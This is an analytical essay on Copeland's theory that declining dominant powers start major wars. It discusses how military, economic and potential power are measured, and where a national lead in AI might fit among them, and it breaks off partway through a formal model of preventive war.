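# Military, economic and potential power as measures of decline when AI drives the shift

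## Copeland's theory: why a dominant state that fears decline may risk war

Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) sets out dynamic differentials theory, which explains what causes the largest wars in international relations. Its main prediction is that the danger comes from a state that has the strongest armed forces and whose leaders expect it to decline. The theory bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because the United States leads China in AI and might lose that lead. Copeland measures decline in military power, economic power and potential power (resources that a country has not yet turned into output). How dangerous it would be to lose an AI lead depends a good deal on which kind of power the lead belongs to.

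Copeland is a professor of international affairs, and the University of Virginia's *Dale Copeland* page lists among his research interests how rising and falling power affects the behavior of states. He is a realist, one of a school of scholars who explain war by the distribution of power among states that have no government above them. When he wrote, realists disagreed about which distributions lead to war. Classical realists such as Hans Morgenthau held that a balance of power keeps the peace and that an imbalance tempts the strongest state to attack. Kenneth Waltz and other neorealists focused on the number of great powers and thought two were safer than many. Hegemonic stability theorists thought that a single unchallenged leader keeps order and that war comes when a second state catches up.

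Copeland criticizes Morgenthau and Waltz for looking at power at a single moment and leaving out the trend in relative power, above all the trend that leaders expect. Europe's two alliances were about equal in 1914 and fought anyway. The number of great powers can stay the same through years of peace and then through a war, so it cannot explain why peace gave way to war.

### Major war, relative power and preventive war

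Copeland defines a major war as an all-out war that involves every great power in a system and could eliminate one of them as a sovereign state. Wei Zongyou (韦宗友, 2002), in *对大战起源的另一种现实主义解读* ("Another realist reading of the origins of major war"), points out that this definition excludes the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the Vietnam War. Both cost many lives, but the first was a war between two states and the second was a regional war.

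Relative power is a state's power compared with that of its rivals, so a state can grow and still decline relative to them. If a country with an output of 100 grows by 2 per cent a year and a rival with an output of 60 grows by 6 per cent, both get richer every year, but the rival overtakes the first country in the fourteenth year.

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up the reasoning as "better now than later" and distinguishes preventive war from pre-emption, in which the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike and wants the advantage of the first blow. A state that starts a preventive war may face no attack for years. Its leaders worry more about the shift in power than about the quarrel over which the fighting begins. They may even try to provoke the other side into attacking first, so that it takes the blame.

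Levy observes that even a limited shift in power can be enough, without the rival being on course to overtake, if it carries the rival across a military threshold. Levy gives nuclear weapons as the clearest example: Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. Levy's earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), traces the motive to leaders' perception that their state's "military power and potential" are falling behind, and to their fear of the consequences.

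### The three claims

Copeland assumes that states act rationally, seek security, and cannot be certain what other states will want in the future. He bases three claims on these assumptions.

Copeland's central claim is that a dominant military power in decline is the state most likely to begin a major war, because it is strong now and expects to be weaker later. A weak state that fears the future has a motive for war but little chance of winning, while a dominant state whose lead is still growing has the means but no reason to hurry.

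How much military superiority such a state needs to attack depends on the number of great powers. In a multipolar system, with several great powers, it needs a significant military lead because the others may combine against it. In a bipolar system, with only two, it can attack when the two are roughly equal, and sometimes when it is the weaker one.

Finally, major war becomes more probable when leaders see the decline as deep and inevitable, meaning that they expect a long fall and know of no present policy that would stop it. Economic and potential power matter here because together they form the base from which a state builds its armed forces. A government with the best army in the world can look at a rival's larger or faster-growing base and conclude that its own army will not stay the best.

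War is the most extreme of several responses, however, and Copeland does not predict that every declining dominant state will attack. In Wei's account of the argument, rational leaders prefer a hard-line policy, or even provoking a crisis, if that would halt the decline at less risk than war. But when the rival responds, tension rises, and the two sides can end up in the war the policy was meant to avoid. Leaders therefore have to weigh the chance of an unintended war against the consequences of continued decline. Copeland uses this trade-off to explain the crises of the Cold War as well as the wars before it.

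### Uncertain intentions, and the case for waiting

A declining state may fear a rival's growth even if its leaders believe, correctly, that the rival has no designs on them today. They still have to plan for whoever governs the rival in twenty years, with more power and perhaps with other aims. The rival cannot remove this fear by promising restraint, because nobody could hold it to the promise once it was strong enough to break it. Political scientists call this the commitment problem, and they count it among the very few ways in which rational states can end up at war. The leaders may also fear outcomes other than invasion, and Levy includes the loss of bargaining leverage, demands that grow as the rival does, and a later war on worse terms.

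Uncertainty alone may not fully explain why a declining state risks war. Levy gives more weight to the rival's expected intentions, arguing that leaders are more drawn to preventive war when they expect the rival to exploit its new position, for instance because of an unresolved territorial dispute. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without a fight, and American leaders did not attack when the Soviet Union, and later China, developed nuclear weapons. If uncertainty comes in degrees, the same loss of position can frighten one government much more than another, and a theory that assumes constant uncertainty cannot explain the difference.

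The same logic gives a rising state a strong reason to wait. With each year, its chances improve and it has to sacrifice less to get its way, and it may get what it wants without fighting. Copeland adds that this holds even for a greedy state. If its leaders want prestige or the rewards of leadership, they will gain more of both by fighting at the peak of their strength, when they can win quickly and with few losses.

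The hegemonic stability theorists Copeland mainly has in mind, A. F. K. Organski and Robert Gilpin, expect the rising state to attack. In Organski's power transition theory, the dominant state has arranged the international order to suit itself, and a dissatisfied challenger fights for the status and benefits that the order denies it. Organski wrote in 1958 that the challenger strikes before it overtakes the dominant state, but in 1980, after a fuller study of the cases, he and Jacek Kugler concluded that it strikes afterwards. Levy, in a review for DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020), *Roundtable XII-2*, judges the question still unresolved, and notes that Organski himself thought it "foolish" for a rising state to attack while it was weaker. Gilpin fits the contrast with Copeland less neatly than Copeland suggests. Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, argues that the uneven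 growth of power drives war, but in his account of the Peloponnesian War, Sparta, the declining leader, delivers the ultimatum that forces Athens to declare war. Levy lists Gilpin's theory with Copeland's among those that rely on preventive logic. Copeland disagrees more sharply with Organski, but Levy treats an attack by the rising state and a preventive war by the declining one as two possible outcomes, and thinks a shift in power might lead to either.

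### The historical record

Copeland tests the theory on ten historical periods, which contain thirteen wars or crises. Seven are wars from before 1900. Three of these were between two leading powers: Athens against Sparta, Carthage against Rome, and France against the Habsburgs. The other four, the Thirty Years War, the wars of Louis XIV, the Seven Years War and the Napoleonic Wars, involved several. The remaining six are the two world wars, the start of the Cold War, two crises over Berlin and the Cuban missile crisis. For the twentieth century, he studied German, British, French, Austrian and American documents.

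Copeland finds that a declining great power brought on all seven of the earlier wars, and that German leaders began both world wars only after they saw Germany declining. He also finds that in the main crises of the early Cold War, the side that foresaw its own decline made the dangerous move. He admits one anomaly, the Seven Years War of 1756–63. He counts a declining power as the initiator there too, so the war presumably doesn't fit because Prussia, which struck first, was one of the smaller great powers and not a dominant one.

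William Reed (2001), reviewing *The Origins of Major War*, called Copeland's diagnosis and prescription "substantially correct", though he credited the book with only "some evidence" for the link between power differentials and war. Wei also admired the book. His main reservation is that readers may not accept German fear of Russia's growth as the chief cause of both world wars. This brief objection is serious because both wars are central cases for the theory and have well-known rival explanations, such as Hitler's ambitions for the second and German leaders' hope of escaping a domestic crisis for the first.

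Benjamin Fordham, in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, objected that a later book of Copeland's studied only crises, wars and the periods that led up to them, and so left out great powers that stayed on good terms. The list of thirteen looks open to the same objection. It can show that the leaders who fought feared decline, but not how often leaders who feared decline chose peace. Joseph Parent, who studied declining great powers with Paul MacDonald, describes them as very cautious and calls decline "one of the biggest causes of peace" (Notre Dame Research, *Joseph Parent on what happens when great powers decline*). Both findings can be true, since most great powers may respond to decline with caution while the rare major war still tends to begin with one that did not. In that case, the theory is more useful for identifying who would start a major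 war than for estimating how likely one is.

Levy finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained than other states from fighting preventive wars, but thinks it too strong to say that they never fight them. One reason for the constraint is that elected leaders immediately face the consequences of a war that goes badly, but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors.

Copeland applied the theory to the United States and China at the end of the book. China's economy had been growing two or three times as fast as that of any other great power, and he estimated that at this pace it would match American national product within a few decades. He still saw little immediate danger. By Wei's account, Copeland found the United States dominant in military, economic and potential power, and China still a developing country with a thin industrial base and most of its people in farming,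 so he advised Washington to keep engaging with it. The harder choice would come ten or twenty years later, when American leaders would decide based less on China's goodwill than on how deep and inevitable they judged their own decline to be. That interval has now passed. Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate* describes Copeland's more recent advice, which is to deter Chinese expansion with military strength in East Asia while assuring Beijing that trade will continue as long as it avoids aggression.

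### What a lead in AI consists of

Output and farm labour are fairly easy to count, but a lead in AI is harder to measure, partly because a country can lead in one aspect of AI without leading in others.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a computer adjusts during training. Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run models. It comes mostly from AI chips, which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time and which companies install by the thousand in data centres. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights, and anyone in any country with enough compute can then run or adapt the model. An open-weight model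 therefore adds less to a country's relative power than its quality would suggest, because the country's rivals get the model too.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. There is no agreed test for either, which will make it harder for leaders to judge how close a rival is to building one.

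Leaders have feared different kinds of loss. Levy writes that German leaders in 1914 worried most about the forces Russia would have in the field by 1917, whereas Japan's leaders in 1941 worried about resource shortages and an American economy they could not keep up with. In his view, scholars have yet to explore whether armies, economic strength, technological breakthroughs or population shifts alarm a declining state most. AI could plausibly count as more than one of these, so it is unclear which of Copeland's scales a lead in AI belongs on. Some AI may be usable as a weapon now, some is a product that firms sell, and some is capacity whose value lies in what people might build with it later.

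## The three kinds of power and the borders between them

Copeland's three kinds of power differ in how much a government must still do before it can use them to fight. Military power is the armed force a state can use now or after mobilising its reserves and stored equipment. Economic power is a state's total economic activity relative to that of other states. It is usually measured by gross national product (GNP) or gross domestic product (GDP), which both count the market value of what a country produces in a year. Potential power consists of the human and physical resources that could become economic output but have not yet done so. Copeland includes population, raw material reserves, technological level, education and unused fertile land.

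Many writers use "potential" more broadly than Copeland does, for anything that could help build an army, including a working steel mill. Copeland would count the mill as economic power, because its steel is already part of national product, and would count only the ore still in the ground as potential power.

### From resources to output to armed force

A country with ore has to open a mine, build a railway and a steel mill, and train people to run them before it has any output. To make a tank, it then has to send some of the steel to an arms factory, and the finished tank needs fuel, a crew and officers who know how to use it.

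Turning potential into output can take decades. Russia had an enormous population throughout the nineteenth century but industrialised much more slowly than Britain, France or Germany, as John Mearsheimer explains in *Wealth and Power*, a chapter of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*. Between 1914 and 1917 Russian factories made 3.3 million rifles, while German factories made about 8.5 million. In 1915 some Russian soldiers had no weapon until others fell. Stalin's forced industrialisation in the 1930s changed this in about ten years, and from 1941 to 1945 the Soviet Union made more rifles than Germany and more than twice as many tanks.

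The Russian army of 1915 also shows that people can become military power without going through industry first. A government can conscript a farm worker directly, but industry must process iron ore before an army can use it. A state with a large population can therefore raise a large army quite quickly, but may still lack the rifles to arm it.

The political economist Klaus Knorr gives some idea in *Military Power Potential* of how long it takes to turn economic output into armed force. Germany's production of combat munitions in 1939 was only 20 per cent of its 1944 level, and American military production also took several years to peak. Knorr expected the change to go faster where civilian goods already resemble military ones and where workers and machines can switch easily between uses. New designs take longer, because a major weapon system needs years of development before production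 can begin.

The amount of output a state can convert into military power is also limited. Knorr cites the economist Arthur Pigou's calculation that industrial countries in the early twentieth century could divert about half of their productive capacity to war. They could do so by producing more, consuming less, investing less, and letting machines and buildings wear out. The last two reduce what the country can produce later, so a state that arms heavily for a long time may speed up the decline it is worried about.

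Both world wars lasted long enough for industry to meet the needs of the fighting. Knorr thought an all-out nuclear war would not, since the decisive blows would probably fall within days and destroy most of the factories, so a state would have to fight with the forces it already had. Its wider resources would still matter in peacetime, because they determine how well it can keep up in an arms race. AI might shorten some of the delays in mobilization, but the figures above come from wars that relied on factories and conscripts.

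### Four hard cases

A shipyard that builds ferries counts as economic power because the ferries are part of national product. It is also closer to military power than most economic assets, since a navy would need the same kinds of docks, cranes and welders for landing ships. If the yard runs out of orders and stands idle, it becomes potential power even though its docks are unchanged, because the classification depends on how the country is using the yard.

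An untapped oil field is potential power because it is a reserve of raw material, but only if someone has a use for oil. David Baldwin points out in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) that before the nineteenth century neither oil nor uranium was a source of power, because no one had any use for them. A country's potential can therefore grow without the country finding or building anything, when someone invents a use for what it already has. Inventions can also make potential less valuable, a possibility Mauro Gilli raises in H-Diplo's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a set of reviews of a book by the political scientist Michael Beckley. Gilli suggests that if automation replaces workers on a large scale, China's shrinking working-age population could turn from a liability into an asset.

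A trained reservist is part of military power, because Copeland's definition includes the force available after mobilisation. She probably also has a civilian job, say as an electrician, and that work counts in national product. When the army calls her up, the economy loses that work, so an analyst who adds the reserves to the army and still counts all of peacetime output will overestimate the country's strength in a war.

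A patent that nobody uses produces no goods or weapons, so it can only be potential power. It adds little to relative power, though, because patent offices normally publish the inventions they protect, which lets a rival's engineers read the document, and the owner's right to stop others from using the invention ends at the border. A firm's secret manufacturing process could lead to the same output at home but would add much more to relative power.

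### The trouble with "technological level"

The patent is easy to classify because it is idle, but most technology is in use. Better machine tools raise a country's output per worker, and therefore its GDP, while better radar strengthens its air force. If an analyst also counts "technological level" as potential power, the same technology may be counted three times.

Education and population have the same problem in a milder form, since most engineers, and most adults, already work. A farmer might produce $1,000 worth of food a year on a small plot but be able to produce $10,000 worth of goods in a factory. The $1,000 is already economic power, and only the other $9,000 is potential. Copeland lists population as a whole, but his definition of potential power, resources that have *not yet* become output, seems to require subtracting what people already produce.

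One way out is to count technology as part of wealth, not as a separate item. Mearsheimer does this because the industries with the newest technology supply the most advanced weapons, as steel did in the nineteenth century and jet aircraft in the twentieth. This avoids the double counting but can miss a technological lag that has not yet reduced wealth, as his own account of the Soviet Union in the early 1980s suggests. Soviet industry was falling behind in computers, but Soviet GNP had not dropped abruptly relative to America's. Soviet leaders expected that to come later, along with inferior weapons. Gilli quotes the chief of the Soviet general staff, who said in 1983 that Soviet arms could not match the quality of American ones "for a generation or two". He thought catching up would take an economic revolution, and wondered whether that was possible without a political one. The next year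 the Soviet leadership dismissed the chief, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, for saying in public that Soviet industry was falling badly behind.

Ogarkov was describing what the Soviet Union would be able to make in ten or twenty years, not a loss of tanks or current output, and potential power is the only one of Copeland's scales that covers this. Technological level should therefore stay on the list, but only for knowledge and skill that a country has not yet put into its products or weapons, and for its capacity to produce more such knowledge and skill. Knorr thought this capacity, which rests on a country's scientists and engineers, had become "the most precious resource" of the leading military powers. Even this capacity partly overlaps with national product, which already includes the scientists' salaries but not the discoveries they have yet to make.

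### A rule for sorting assets

These cases suggest three questions to put, in this order, to each use of an asset:

1. Could the armed forces use it now, or after calling up people and equipment that already exist? If so, it is military power.
2. If not, does it already produce output that national product includes? If so, it is economic power.
3. If it does neither, would someone have to build, train, invent or invest before it produced anything? If so, it is potential power, and the analyst should write down which step is missing and how long it would take.

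An asset with two uses, like the reservist, can appear on two scales, but each use should count only once. An asset can also, like the farmer, produce some output now and have the capacity to produce much more.

The words "that already exist" keep the whole economy from counting as military power. With five years of mobilisation, a ferry yard can build a fleet, and almost any factory can make something an army needs. The border will still be blurred in places. A finished ferry can carry troops within days if the navy has planned for it, so it is more like the reservist than the yard. A factory that could switch to artillery shells in a week is harder to place. Any cut-off will be a little arbitrary, but using the same one for both countries matters more than exactly where it falls.

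### Knorr, Mearsheimer and RAND

Knorr's *War Potential of Nations* (1956) draws the borders differently, dividing a country's latent military strength into economic capacity, the will to fight, and the administrative skill of its government. Both Copeland's economic power and his potential power would fall under economic capacity. The other two components explain how much of that capacity reaches the army, and how efficiently. In a later article, Knorr calls the will to fight "military motivation" and describes it as people's willingness to give up other things they value, such as income, leisure and safety. A rich country whose citizens refuse to do so has less military potential than one would expect from its factories. Knorr admits that nobody can measure motivation or administrative competence properly, and that even for economic capacity there was no way to calculate totals comparable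 across countries.

Mearsheimer uses only two categories. Military power rests mainly on a state's army and the air and naval forces that support it. Latent power is what a state can draw on to build those forces, chiefly its wealth and population. He measures latent power by wealth alone, reasoning that a country needs a large population to build great total wealth, but that a large population does not guarantee wealth. His indicator gives equal weight to iron and steel production and to energy consumption for 1816 to 1960, and he uses GNP after 1960.

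Mearsheimer avoids GNP for the earlier period partly because it misleads when countries are at different stages of development. Britain and Russia had similar GNPs between 1815 and 1914, but Russian peasants ate much of what they produced, which left the state little to spend on arms. This is a good reason to look beyond total output when measuring what a state could mobilise today. But this approach also means that his measure captures little of what a poor, populous country might become. Yet when he explains why the United States was already worried about China, whose armed forces he then considered relatively weak, he cites its population of more than 1.2 billion and its rapidly modernising economy. Much of that worry is about potential power in Copeland's sense.

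Wealth does not turn into armed force at a fixed rate either. Between 1840 and 1860 Britain had close to 70 per cent of the wealth of Europe's great powers, by Mearsheimer's indicator, but it did not build an army that could threaten France or Russia, because the Channel made a large army very hard to use on the continent and unnecessary for defence at home. States also differ in how efficiently they turn wealth into weapons. In 1942, after occupying much of the Soviet Union's industrial territory, Germany seems to have had more than three times its economic strength, but Germany made 9,200 tanks that year while the Soviet Union made 24,446.

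The US Army sponsored a study that looks closely at this conversion. Tellis, Bially and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, wanted to help intelligence analysts judge whether a country was becoming a serious rival to the United States. They wrote it for RAND, an American research organisation, and divided national power into three parts:

- National resources are technology, enterprise, human resources, capital and physical resources.
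- National performance covers the pressure a country faces from abroad, the capacity of its state to direct society and raise resources, and the ideas that guide its decisions.
- Military capability covers what the armed forces receive, how well they convert it into usable force, and how well they can fight.

National performance is the part of Tellis and colleagues' framework that has no counterpart among Copeland's scales. It is meant to explain why two countries with similar resources end up with very different armies. Tellis and colleagues deliberately offer no formula for combining the measures into a total, and they recommend the framework for close study of a few countries, one at a time. It is therefore useful for identifying what might go wrong when a state converts resources into military power, but not much help in judging which of two states is ahead.

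*Why the Rich Won* (Harrison, 2004) found that countries' levels of economic development explain most of the variation in how far they mobilised their economies in the two world wars, with some exceptions. Harrison calls this something of a puzzle, because it leaves little room for other factors that historians usually stress. The result is hard to reconcile with the weight that Knorr and the RAND framework give to will and competence, though it concerns the share of the economy that states mobilised and not how well they used it. The exceptions can also be important, as Soviet tank production in 1942 shows.

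### Beckley's net measure

In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley argues that gross figures such as population and GDP are misleading because they leave out costs. A country has to feed, police and protect its people before it can spend anything on competing with other states, so an analyst should subtract its liabilities from its assets. Since these costs are hard to add up for every country, he approximates the result by multiplying GDP, which stands for the size of the economy, by GDP per head, which stands for its efficiency.

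Consider two invented countries:

| | Large country | Rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000 million | 200 million |
| GDP | $12 trillion | $10 trillion |
| GDP per head | $12,000 | $50,000 |
| GDP (in trillions) × GDP per head (in thousands) | 144 | 500 |

The large country's GDP is 20 per cent higher than the rich country's, but the rich country is about three and a half times as powerful on Beckley's measure.

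The multiplication is a rough stand-in for net resources, and here it exaggerates the difference. If meeting each person's basic needs costs $5,000 a year, the large country spends $5 trillion and has $7 trillion left. The rich country spends $1 trillion and has $9 trillion left, a lead of about 29 per cent. If basic needs cost $2,500 a person, both countries have $9.5 trillion left, and at any lower cost the large country leads.

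Beckley's measure multiplies GDP by GDP per head, so it equals GDP squared divided by population. Squaring makes the result very sensitive to errors in GDP. In his introduction to the H-Diplo roundtable, Christopher Layne puts Soviet GDP at no more than 40 per cent of America's even at its peak. Beckley, in his reply, puts it at roughly 60 per cent, with income per head at half the American level, which implies a Soviet population about 1.2 times as large as the American one. With that population, the Soviet Union would score 30 per cent of the American level on Beckley's GDP estimate and about 13 per cent on Layne's 40 per cent figure. The United States would then be either about three times as powerful as its rival or more than seven times.

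Beckley's formula and Copeland's list also treat population in opposite ways. If a country's population doubles and its GDP stays the same, Beckley's measure falls by half, while Copeland would say that the country's potential power has grown. Both can be right, because the extra people are an expense this year but may be workers in twenty years. Beckley's measure is best understood as a correction to economic power rather than a direct estimate of potential power.

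Reviewers of Beckley's book found other problems. Emma Ashford thought his measure was probably better than GDP, but objected that it leaves out factors he himself considers essential, such as human capital and the cost of security. Joshua Shifrinson pointed out that by Beckley's own figures the United States had nearly nine times the net resources of the Soviet Union, yet the two were rival superpowers through more than forty years of Cold War. Germany and the Soviet Union both became great powers while often neglecting their people's welfare, so welfare costs may be less of an obstacle than Beckley assumes. Beckley replied that the Soviet Union spent more on defence than the United States did and had an army that might have overrun central Europe. This is a fair answer about the Soviet threat, but in giving it he concedes that a state can make up for low net resources by converting more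 of what it has into military power.

### Are resources the same as power?

All of these schemes treat power as something a state has, but many political scientists would object that power is a relationship. Robert Dahl defined one actor's power over another as the extent to which it can get the other to do something it would not otherwise do. Lists of resources do not predict this kind of power very well. Tellis and colleagues cite research finding that, in disputes and wars between 1816 and 1976, the side that was militarily stronger on the eve of war won less than half the time.

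The usual explanation for a stronger side's failure is that it lacked the skill or the will to use its resources. Baldwin thinks this excuses the analyst too easily. Resources that work in one situation may be useless in another, so a state that seems to have played its cards badly may have "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Nuclear weapons can deter a nuclear attack, but they don't win over the population of a distant country, and they would hurt a state's chances of getting one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations. Money can buy almost any economic resource, but nothing converts one kind of political influence into another as easily. Baldwin argues that analysts have to say who is trying to get whom to do what before they call anything a source of power.

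Mearsheimer accepts that resources often fail to predict who wins. Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812 with 449,000 men against 211,000 in the Russian front-line armies, and he lost almost all of his men, largely because of disease, weather and a Russian strategy of retreat. Mearsheimer still gives three reasons for not defining power by results. First, nobody could assess the balance of power until the war was over. Second, one would have to conclude that Russia was more powerful than France in 1812, and North Vietnam more powerful than the United States. Third, explaining a victory by the winner's power would be circular if power just means winning.

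Baldwin's demand is reasonable, but Copeland's theory largely meets it. The theory concerns which resources would help a state survive an all-out war among great powers, or a long period of arming for one. Armies, factories and people obviously matter there. Knorr notes that the coalition with more manpower and economic resources won both world wars, though he adds that generalship, surprise, morale and geography also affect such outcomes. Baldwin's criticism would apply much more strongly if the theory were meant to predict who gets their way in trade talks or a UN vote.

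Copeland's theory is about what leaders do when they expect to decline, so it requires that leaders count resources, which they do, but not that resources measure power correctly. According to Knorr, statesmen and officers continually compare the power and potential of other countries, often very crudely and by intuition, because they could not do their jobs otherwise. American leaders took the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 as a sign that Soviet capabilities might one day exceed their own. Ashford and Layne both stress that policymakers' perceptions may differ from the measured balance, and Layne adds that war becomes more likely when two rivals both misjudge it.

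The choice of measure can therefore affect how alarmed a government is. Suppose that in the invented example the large country grows by 5 per cent a year, the rich one grows by 2 per cent, and neither population changes. If the rich country's leaders look at GDP, they will see that their rival has already passed them and is pulling away, but if they use Beckley's measure, they will expect to stay ahead until the twenty-second year.

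## Deep and inevitable decline: what the words mean and when they favour war

A government that expects a rival to gain on it also has to judge what Copeland calls the depth and inevitability of its own state's decline. Depth is how far the state expects to fall before its position stabilises. Inevitability is how certain its leaders are that it will fall if it keeps its present policies.

Economic and potential power help leaders estimate how deep a decline will be. Suppose a state and its rival have equal armies, but the rival's base of economic and potential power is three times as large and the rival has only begun to use it. If both eventually turn their bases into armed force at the same rate, the state's share of their combined military power will drop from 50 to 25 per cent, which threatens its survival. If the rival's base is only a tenth larger, the share will drop to about 48 per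 cent, which may be just as certain but doesn't threaten the state's survival.

Copeland uses "inevitable" in a weaker sense than usual. Wikisum's *Copeland*, unsigned student notes on the book, lists the variable as the probability that the dominant state will decline "in the absence of 'strong' action". A decline can therefore be inevitable in Copeland's sense and still be preventable. For example, a firm that loses money every month will go bankrupt if it changes nothing, but it may be able to cut its costs.

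War becomes attractive only if the alternatives also look hopeless. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a debate about how the First World War began, Copeland describes the reasoning of a state that is declining deeply and can do little about it. He separates this from the belief that war is inevitable. In his account, French leaders in late July 1914 thought Germany would attack whatever they did, so their only choice was whether to fight with allies or without them. Only German leaders reasoned preventively in Copeland's sense. They could have had peace, and they had to decide whether it was worth having if Russia kept growing.

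### Three forms of decline

Copeland distinguishes three forms of decline, and the remedies short of war differ from one to the next.

In entrenched relative stagnation, the state's base grows more slowly than the rival's. The state may still have the larger economy, but its lead shrinks every year, and its military lead eventually shrinks too. The obvious remedy is economic reform, investment or better schooling. But reform takes years, and people who profit from the existing arrangements usually oppose it. Money spent on factories and universities cannot also go to the army, so the military position may get worse before it gets better. Part of the rival's faster growth may also come from adopting methods the leading state already uses, and the leading state cannot grow faster the same way. Soviet leaders tried reform in the second half of the 1980s, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991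 without having started a major war.

A stagnating state can also try to slow its rival's growth. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, cite a model by the political scientist Peter Schram in which a declining power uses low-level conflict to slow the shift in power and so avoids a larger war. Trade restrictions might have a similar effect, but they can also make the rival fear its own decline. An essay in *The American Interest* argues that the American oil embargo of 1941 convinced Japan's leaders that they had to act before they lost the economic means to fight.

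A state can also decline because its military strength rests on an inferior base. Its economy may be growing as fast as its rival's, but the rival can build a larger army once it draws on people and resources it has not yet used. An arms race is a poor remedy because the rival can spend more, and for longer. Admiral Yamamoto, who had seen the car factories of Detroit and the oil fields of Texas, warned that Japan lacked "the national power for a naval race with America". Alliances are a better remedy because an ally adds its own base, but the ally may also be getting weaker or may refuse to fight.

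Power oscillation is a short-term loss of position to a rival that is arming or building alliances more successfully. The state's base may be as large as the rival's or larger, so it can usually recover by arming faster or finding allies of its own. But weapons take years to build, and the rival may attack or demand concessions in the meantime. The Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 would have improved the Soviet Union's position within weeks, although neither side's economy had changed. The United States could afford to build more missiles in reply, but not before the ones in Cuba were ready. It imposed a naval blockade instead, at some risk of war.

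### Germany in 1914 and the United States in 1945

Germany had a very strong army in 1914, but its leaders thought the population and resources behind it were too small. Russia had three times Germany's population and forty times its land, and it was industrialising. An arms race could only have delayed Russia from overtaking Germany, because Russia could keep adding soldiers, railways and factories after Germany had reached its limit. On 6 July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, told his secretary that "the future belongs to Russia, which grows and grows". Copeland also points out that Germany held Austria-Hungary back from attacking Serbia in the winter of 1912–13, when German military preparations were unfinished, but urged it on in July 1914, when German military power was at its peak.

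Scholars disagree about what this proves (Jervis and colleagues). Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Germany feared decline, but thinks it was gambling on a local war in the Balkans and did not want a general one. Copeland replies that Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, when a settlement was still possible and many weeks before it expected to fight there, and he concludes that German leaders were afraid peace might break out. Stephen Schuker doubts that the fear of decline was justified, because German leaders had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile. Robert Jervis finds the fear reasonable. Schuker's objection challenges Copeland's assumption that a state has to treat a stronger neighbour as a danger when it cannot know what that neighbour will want, not the claim that Russia was gaining on Germany. If Trachtenberg is right, fear of decline still helped to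 cause the war, but by making German leaders accept the risk of a general war.

In 1945 the United States had a much larger economy than the Soviet Union, factories that the war had left intact, and the only atomic bombs. Copeland argues that American leaders still worried about decline, because the Soviet Union had a large population and vast resources to develop once it recovered. But these advantages gave American leaders a better first step than starting a war. They could arm, help Western Europe recover and build alliances there, and the Soviet Union would have to match all this from a smaller economy. The policy also made Soviet leaders more suspicious, and Copeland argues that it did much to start the Cold War.

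Despite their country's superior base, some American strategists in the late 1940s and early 1950s wanted to fight before the Soviet Union had usable nuclear weapons, as did the philosopher Bertrand Russell. President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the United States would have to stay strong enough to deter a Soviet attack, but that the cost of doing so indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses the letter to show that a state may prefer war even if it can keep up with its rival, because keeping up is so expensive. In the simplest version of his argument, both states care about the future almost as much as the present, and neither gains much by attacking first. At least one of them then prefers war if their combined spending on arms takes a larger share of their resources every year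 than a war would permanently destroy. If they spend 10 per cent, a war that destroyed 8 per cent would meet this condition, but one that destroyed 30 per cent would not.

### Why the rising state cannot always buy peace

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so in principle both would always prefer some settlement to fighting. The rising state could give up territory or influence now and promise to share its later gains, but the commitment problem limits how much of that promise the declining state can believe.

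Powell works out when even the rising state's most generous offer is too small to prevent war. If the declining state fights today, it can expect to win a certain share of everything the two are dividing, both now and later. The rising state has to offer something worth at least as much. It can hand over everything available today, but its promises about later periods are believable only up to what the declining state could still get by fighting then. If what it hands over today and the believable part of its promises are together worth less than fighting now, the declining state attacks.

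In Powell's model, a shift in power can lead to war even when both states know everything relevant about each other. Many other models rely on misjudgment, with each state hiding its strength or determination and the other offering too little. War in Powell's model requires the shift in power from one period to the next to be larger than the surplus, which is the amount the two sides together save by not fighting, so the shift has to be both large and fast.

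### A worked illustration

The following small model is an illustration built on Powell's account, and is not Copeland's own. It adds a probability that the decline will happen. Two states divide a stake worth 1 in each period, and the model uses five quantities:

- *p* is the declining state's chance of winning a war now. The winner gets the whole stake from then on.
- *c* is the cost of war to the declining state in each period, so war is worth *p* − *c* per period.
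- *δ* (delta) is the weight the state gives to the next period compared with this one. If *δ* is 0.9, a gain next period counts for 90 per cent of the same gain today.
- *q* is the probability that the decline happens, and stands for inevitability.
- *d* is how much the state's chance of winning then falls, and stands for depth. The fall comes in the next period and is permanent.

An income of 1 in every period has a total value of 1/(1 − *δ*), so a war now is worth:

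(*p* − *c*) / (1 − *δ*)

Now suppose the state waits, and the rising state gives it the whole stake today. From the next period on, the rising state offers only just enough to prevent war. That is *p* − *c* if there has been no decline and *p* − *c* − *d* if there has. If the second figure is negative, the declining state gets zero, because it can always choose not to fight. A decline therefore costs it either *d* or *p* − *c* per period, whichever is smaller, which is written min(*d*, *p* − *c*). Waiting is worth:

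1 + [*δ* / (1 − *δ*)] × [*p* − *c* − *q*·min(*d*, *p* − *c*)]

The state prefers war if the first expression is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* and then subtracting *δ*(*p* − *c*) from each gives:

(1 − *δ*)(*p* − *c*) > (1 − *δ*) − *δq*·min(*d*, *p* − *c*)

Rearranging the terms and dividing by *δ* gives the condition for war:

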